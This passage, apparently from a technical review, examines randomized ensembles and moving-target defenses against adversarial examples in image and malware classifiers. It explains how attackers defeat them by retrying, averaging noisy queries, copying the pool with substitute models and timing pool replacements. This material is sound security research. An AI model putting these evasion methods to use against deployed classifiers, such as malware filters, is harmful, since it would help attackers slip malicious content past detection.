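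The highest accuracies under attack on CIFAR-10 come from much larger single networks. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% under AutoAttack with the same perturbation budget, more than 20 points above the best BARRE pool. They used a very large network and extra synthetic training images. BARRE's networks were small and were trained without extra data, so its few points of improvement matter mainly to a defender who can't run a large network on every query.

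### Training the whole mixture as a game

BARRE freezes each member before it adds the next. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, instead train all the members and their odds together. They treat training as a game in which the defender chooses a probability distribution over networks and the attacker chooses one over perturbations for each image. Their algorithm, Fully Randomized Adversarial Training (FRAT), repeats three steps:

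1. Perturb the training images with a version of PGD that adds random noise and aims at the whole mixture.
2. Update every network on the same perturbed images.
3. Multiply each network's probability by $\exp(-\eta'\ell_j)$, where $\ell_j$ is its average loss and $\eta'$ is a step size, then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one.

Networks with lower losses therefore get more of the queries. Xie and colleagues prove that an idealized, continuous version of FRAT approaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The proof assumes that the networks start spread over the entire space of possible weights, and that training mostly shifts probability among them while barely changing each network. In practice, FRAT trains two to four networks with ordinary gradient steps, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The game also uses the networks' losses, which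 differ from their error rates.

On CIFAR-10, one adversarially trained network was 47.6% accurate under the combined attack, compared with 48.5% for a FRAT mixture of two networks and 49.4% for a mixture of four. Each training step for the mixture of four took 4.4 times as long. A mixture of four trained with an earlier method, by Meunier and colleagues, was 47.3% accurate, slightly worse than the single network.

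FRAT's gain is modest, and Xie and colleagues tested it with an averaged form of PGD, not ARC. Replacing an averaged attack with the strongest ARC lowered the accuracy of the five independently trained ResNet-20s by 3.5 points, about twice FRAT's gain. FRAT trains all its networks on the same perturbed images, so it has no direct way to make them fail on different ones.

### Recent ensembles and mixtures of experts

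Later methods combine diversity with broader adversarial training. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes methods that train an ensemble against adversarial examples from various public models, and others that use faster, weaker attacks to save time while encouraging the networks' internal representations to differ.

In *Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) used a mixture of experts with nine ResNet-18s and a small gating network that sets each member's weight based on the input. They first trained one member on clean images, four on FGSM examples and four on PGD examples, then trained all nine together with the gating network. The system runs every member on each query and makes no random choices.

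They report about 64% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 58% for a single network trained on PGD examples. Both figures are probably too high because the attack was weak. It left an undefended ResNet-18 with 37% accuracy, whereas a well-run PGD attack normally brings such a network close to zero. PGD with 50 steps was also only slightly stronger than a single FGSM step, which left the same network with 41%. A six-point lead under this attack is poor evidence that using nine networks justifies the ninefold increase in computation.

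*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) returns to an approach from the early spam-filter work by giving each member different input features. For each query, a random subset of the members makes the prediction. The method scores a feature by how much the original classifier relies on it, plus how little the classifier's accuracy changes when small random noise is added to that feature. These criteria often conflict, because a classifier tends to be most sensitive to the features it relies on most. Random noise is also a weaker test than a deliberate attack. The experiments use synthetic data and an attacker who sees only the predicted classes, and the measure of the defense is how many queries that attacker needs.

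## What happens when the attacker can ask again or study the pool through queries?

A fixed classifier gives the same answer to the same input, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting a perturbation that failed. Random switching picks a model at random for each query, so the same perturbation may work on a later try. If the attacker can retry without limit or penalty, a pool can't be more robust than its weakest member. A black-box attacker can also use queries to learn how the pool behaves, although the random answers slow this down.

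### The nag factor

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a system classifies an input correctly with probability $p$ on each independent draw, it is correct on all $N$ tries with probability $p^N$. Suppose a perturbation fools one of five equally likely models, so that $p=0.8$. A single try succeeds 20% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%.

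This $p$ belongs to a single input, so an evaluator has to calculate $p^N$ for each input and then take the average. Average accuracy over a dataset isn't enough, because two pools can both be 80% accurate under attack and still differ under repeated tries. If the first pool classifies every image correctly with probability 0.8, only 10.7% of images are classified correctly in all of ten tries. The second pool is always right on 80% of images and always wrong on the rest, so its accuracy stays at 80% however often the attacker tries.

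Retries can quickly cancel the benefit of matching-pennies inputs. In the earlier example, the two models had risks of 0.50 and 0.55. One perturbation fooled both models on 25% of inputs, 20% were matching-pennies inputs, and only one model was vulnerable on another 15%. If each model is chosen with equal probability, each try succeeds half the time on the last two groups, so the risk after $N$ tries is $0.25+0.35\,(1-2^{-N})$. The table compares this risk with that of the better model alone and that of the "either" rule, the fixed combination that answers 1 if at least one model does.

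| Tries | Random switching | Better model alone | "Either" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 50% | 40.5% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 50% | 40.5% |
| 3 | 55.6% | 50% | 40.5% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 50% | 40.5% |

By the attacker's second try, the pool is less accurate than its better member. With unlimited tries, the attacker succeeds on every input where at least one member is vulnerable. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained a pool of two ResNet-20s for random switching that was 44.4% accurate against a single try. Against unlimited tries, its accuracy would be at most 41.2%, the accuracy of its weaker member.

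Lucas and colleagues write that $p^N$ can never exceed the accuracy of the same defense with its random choice fixed in advance, which is true on average over the possible fixed choices but not for every input. If the defender fixes the one member the perturbation fools, the fixed version fails every time, while the random version survives the first try 80% of the time. The comparison also assumes that the attacker uses the same perturbation against both versions, but an attacker who knows which member the defender has fixed can design a perturbation for that member.

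### Three defenses with the randomness removed

Lucas and colleagues made deterministic versions of three defenses that add random noise to the input, to find out how much the randomness contributes. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The other two, an energy-based defense and DiffPure, add noise and then use a generative model to clean the image, which should remove the attacker's perturbation along with the noise. The deterministic versions reset the random seed before each prediction, so the noise is always the same.

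Lucas and colleagues first tested retries on randomized smoothing. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the answers into votes of different sizes. At every vote size, repeated tries lowered the random version's accuracy below the fixed version's. Even with 100 copies per vote, the number used in the original defense, some images remain close enough to a tie that the vote can change between tries.

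They then ran PGD on both versions of each defense. With about five or more noisy copies per vote, the two versions of randomized smoothing were equally robust, and the two versions of the energy-based defense were nearly identical. DiffPure, however, was 88% accurate with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. Three patterns were enough to match fresh noise.

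Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning step, since the fixed version kept about three quarters of the original accuracy. But the 21-point loss is large, and it could mean either that fresh noise really protects DiffPure or that it had weakened the attack.

The two-pattern result suggests that the attack was weak. DiffPure with two patterns is much like a pool of two members. If each pattern alone has a risk of 33% and the pair has a risk of 17%, the matching-pennies share must be $33+33-2\times17=32\%$. Nearly every vulnerable image would then have to be a matching-pennies input, even though both members use the same networks and differ only in their noise. More likely, the changing noise interfered with PGD, as it did in tests of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues later broke.

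The paper also argues that randomness hinders evaluators. Randomness makes it harder to check whether a model's loss is smooth, and it disrupts the black-box attacks that researchers use to detect gradient masking. Each new kind of randomness may also need its own attack. With a deterministic defense, an evaluator can search small slices of the input space exhaustively and check whether PGD finds the same errors. Lucas and colleagues did this for the k-Winners-Take-All defense. A single run of PGD found only 63% of the known vulnerable images, while the exhaustive search found 95%.

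They recommend that anyone who proposes a randomized defense also test a deterministic version. This matters most for defenses with too many possible draws to list, because an evaluator can score a small pool exactly.

### One try, many tries and many video frames

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues reply that their theorems concern a different quantity, expected accuracy, which describes the chance of an error on one use or the average error rate over many uses. This is the right measure for a service that handles a million separate inputs and loses about the same amount from each mistake. When an attacker needs only one success, $p^N$ is a better measure.

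How much retries help depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose each try succeeds with probability $s$, and each failed try leads to the attacker being caught with probability $d$. The chance of succeeding before being caught is

$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,d}.$$

With $s=0.2$, the attacker succeeds 20% of the time if every failure gets them caught, 71% if one failure in ten does, and 96% if one in a hundred does. A malware filter has an advantage over an image classifier here, because when it correctly identifies a malicious file, it has also detected an attack and may know who sent the file.

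An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign gets many tries without further effort, because a car's camera photographs the sign again and again. Suppose the car draws from a pool of five equally likely members for each of 15 frames, about half a second of video, and the sticker fools the same members in every frame. The table shows how often the car reads the sign correctly under different rules.

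| Rule | One of five members fooled | Three of five members fooled |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 frames must be right | 3.5% | Almost 0% |
| Most of the 15 frames must be right | 99.6% | 21% |
| One draw for all the frames | 80% | 40% |
| All five members vote on each frame | 100% | 0% |

Switching models on every frame is dangerous if one misread frame is enough to make the car brake. If the car instead acts on the majority of frames, switching becomes a majority vote spread over time, with only one model evaluation per frame. Like an ordinary vote, it will nearly always fail against an attacker who can fool most of the models. In reality, the sticker's effect would also change with distance and angle.

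### Fixing the draw

A defender can stop an attacker from retrying with exactly the same image by making the draw depend on the input. The system could calculate a number from the image and a secret key and use it to pick the member, so the same image would always get the same member. But the attacker can get a new draw by changing one pixel by one step, which people can't see and which rarely affects a classifier. Rounding the pixel values first would make some of these changes useless, but the attacker has thousands of pixels to choose from.

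Another option is to assign each user one secret member permanently. An attacker with one account can no longer get a new draw, but can find out which member the account uses. A white-box attacker has copies of all five members and can prepare four images, each of which a different member misclassifies and the other four get right. The attacker then needs at most four queries to identify the account's member. After that, the attacker faces a single known model, so the pool's average risk rises to the average of its members' own risks, and matching-pennies inputs no longer help the defender. The attacker can also get new draws by opening more accounts.

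Fixing the draw makes more sense when the attacker can't query the victim's system. If every car keeps one of five members, a sticker that fools one member misleads a fifth of the cars in every frame. The same sticker misleads every car a fifth of the time if the cars switch members on each frame. The fixed draw limits how many cars are affected, but those cars can't correct the error by classifying another frame.

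### How random answers disturb a query attack

A black-box attacker without a substitute model has to find a perturbation through queries alone. HopSkipJump, a common attack of this kind, needs only the predicted class. It starts with an image that the system already misclassifies and moves it toward the original image in repeated rounds:

1. Search the line between the two images for the decision boundary, halving the interval after each answer.
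2. Send many slightly different versions of the image at the boundary, and use the answers to estimate which direction leads away from the correct class.
3. Take a step in that direction, then search again for a boundary point closer to the original.

One wrong answer in step 1 can send the search into the wrong half of the interval, and it never returns to the correct half. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) measured this effect on MNIST by replacing some of the answers with random wrong classes. With 5% wrong answers, the median perturbation that HopSkipJump needed rose from 0.006 to 0.022, and with 10% it rose to 0.036. Sending each query three times and taking the majority answer reduced these figures to 0.007 and 0.013.

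Their own attack, PopSkipJump, stayed at 0.006 in all three cases. It estimates how noisy the answers are during the search, chooses the queries that should be most informative, and calculates how many probes it needs for step 2. If each answer is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, the useful signal is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, so an equally good estimate takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many probes. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% noise and four times as many at 25%. At 5% noise, sending every query three times used 2.35 times as many queries as PopSkipJump and gave a slightly worse result.

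Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that several randomized defenses added almost no robustness against PopSkipJump. But those defenses randomized a single base model, and a pool of separate models behaves differently near the boundary. PopSkipJump assumes that the chance of a correct answer changes smoothly along the search line. With two equally likely members, that chance drops in steps, from 1 to 1/2 where the first member fails and from 1/2 to 0 where the second does. Between the steps, each answer is correct with probability 1/2, so small probes give the attacker no information about which way to move. The attacker would have to look for the edges of this region, so PopSkipJump may need changes before it works well on a small pool.

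Some systems also return the probability of each class, which lets the attacker measure small improvements, but switching can hide these too. Suppose two members give the correct class probabilities of 0.90 and 0.70, and a probe lowers both by 0.01. If the queries before and after the change reach different members, the answers differ by about 0.2, mostly because of the switch. The attacker would need to average about 200 queries at each point to reduce the random error in the difference to 0.01.

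An attacker can do this much faster if the system returns exact probabilities. Each member normally gives the same numbers whenever it sees the same image, so repeated queries produce at most five different answers from a pool of five. The attacker would see all five after about 11 queries on average. They can then work out how often the defender draws each member and compare only answers that seem to come from the same one. Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) similarly warn in *Morphence-2.0* that an attacker who guesses the pool's size may be able to work out which model answers each query.

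Research on defenses that add random noise suggests that averaging helps the attacker, but only to a limited extent. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested attackers who averaged five or ten answers per point on CIFAR-10. Averaging weakened the defense even when the total number of queries stayed at 1,000, which left the attacker with a fifth or a tenth as many steps, but some protection remained. According to *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021), averaging helps less when the noise is large compared with the attacker's own probes. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) also stresses that averaging requires extra queries.

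For a switching pool, the average answer is the members' probabilities weighted by the sampling odds, which is the quantity an averaged attack tries to change. With enough queries, a black-box attacker can therefore run roughly the same attack as a white-box attacker, with the same weakness when the members' gradients point in different directions.

Repeating a query can also help the attacker find perturbations that fool many members at once. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, tested an ensemble of 50 linear classifiers on five datasets, including phishing websites and mouse movements. The ensemble chose each answer at random in proportion to its members' votes, which lowered the success of a simple probing attack by an average of 22.9%. A second attacker sent each probe five times and kept it only if all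 five answers were "legitimate". This raised success by 16.7%, leaving a difference of only 5.1% from an ensemble without randomness. A probe that fools half the members passes this filter 3% of the time, compared with 77% for one that fools 95% of them.

### Copying a randomized classifier

The attacker can instead train a substitute classifier on the answers to its queries. Vorobeychik and Li proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a fixed classifier from data, an attacker can efficiently learn to copy it to any desired precision. The defender's answers are ideal training data because at least one classifier of the same type, the defender's own, fits them perfectly.

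As in the two-member case, a fixed copy can't match a larger pool perfectly, but its error is small when the members usually agree. If members $i$ and $j$ disagree on a share $\Delta_{ij}$ of inputs, the attacker's error is at most

$$\min_i\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_j\,\Delta_{ij}.$$

For five equally likely members that disagree with one another on 4% of inputs, the copy is wrong at most 3.2% of the time.

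Vorobeychik and Li then asked how a defender should choose between two classifiers. If the attacker looks for one input that gets past the filter, the defender does best by choosing each classifier with equal probability, and the attack succeeds with probability $1-\Delta/2$. If the attacker tampers with inputs indiscriminately, the defender should usually use only the more accurate classifier, because the damage depends little on which one is in use.

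The formula for targeted attacks implies that making the classifiers more accurate weakens the defense. Against the earlier pair of classifiers, with error rates of 2%, the attack succeeds at least 98% of the time. Both results assume that an input made to fool one classifier also fools the other unless the two disagree on it. This assumption can fail for image networks, so 98% is probably too pessimistic for them.

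An experiment on spam gave a more favorable result. In *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012), a fixed filter was 66.1% accurate under attack, while switching randomly between two filters gave 86.8% accuracy. The test used only 2,000 e-mails and an attack calculated from the paper's own model of spammers.

### Moving-target defenses against malware

Rashid and Such (2023) ran a much larger test in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*. They attacked four published defenses: DeepMTD (a later version of fMTD), Morphence, MTDeep and their own system, StratDef. The classifiers' input was a list of each program's features, such as the permissions and system functions it uses. An attacker could add features to a malicious program, and in the Android datasets also remove some, but only with kinds of changes that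 should keep the program working.

For the substitute attack, Rashid and Such recorded the defense's outputs for at most about 1,500 programs and trained four types of substitute model on them. They submitted a modified program only if it fooled at least three of the four. The query attack used no substitute and copied features from harmless programs into the malware, one at a time and in random order, until the defense classified it as harmless. An attacker with more information started with the features most common in harmless programs. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The query averages also include voting ensembles and a single adversarially trained network.

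| Attack | DREBIN (Android) | AndroZoo (Android) | SLEIPNIR (Windows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, average of all strategies | 56 | 50.3 | 12.9 |
| Substitutes, highest result | 96.3 | 96.1 | 42.3 |
| Queries, random features | 72 | 90.3 | 69 |
| Queries, common features first | 84.6 | 79.6 | 91 |

The substitute figures include only programs that had already fooled the substitutes, so they overstate how often an attacker starting from any given program would succeed. The query results are more worrying because, with random features, most defenses failed within about 100 queries on the Android datasets and 150 on the Windows dataset.

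These results provide less evidence about random switching than the defenses' names suggest, because MTDeep's optimizer put all the probability on one model, so MTDeep never switched, and DeepMTD rarely seemed to replace its models. Rashid and Such also submitted each successful program 100 times, and it succeeded every time against DeepMTD, Morphence and MTDeep. StratDef was the only one of the four whose answers varied from query to query, and programs that had fooled it through substitutes fooled it again 95% of the time on DREBIN, 65% on AndroZoo and 53% on SLEIPNIR.

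StratDef was also among the hardest to fool. The substitute attack succeeded less than 1% of the time against it on AndroZoo, and the random query attack about 20% of the time on DREBIN. This may be partly because it combines different types of model, not just neural networks. But a repeat rate of 53% gives little protection against a persistent attacker. If every program had that rate, an attacker who tried five times would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

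Morphence replaces its whole pool after a set number of queries. Rashid and Such showed that an attacker can estimate this number. They submitted the same program up to 10,000 times and watched for changes in the answer, which suggested a new pool about every 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows this can finish before the pool is replaced, and most of the query attacks needed far fewer than 1,000 queries anyway. Rashid and Such recommend changing models on a schedule that users can't control and watching for suspicious series of queries.

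On a busy service, other people's queries also count toward the limit at which a pool is replaced. If that limit is 1,000 queries, an attacker who sends 1% of the traffic would get only about ten queries to each pool, so even a short attack would span several pools. How much this helps depends on how different the new pools are, and most perturbations that fooled Morphence's first CIFAR-10 pool also fooled the later ones.
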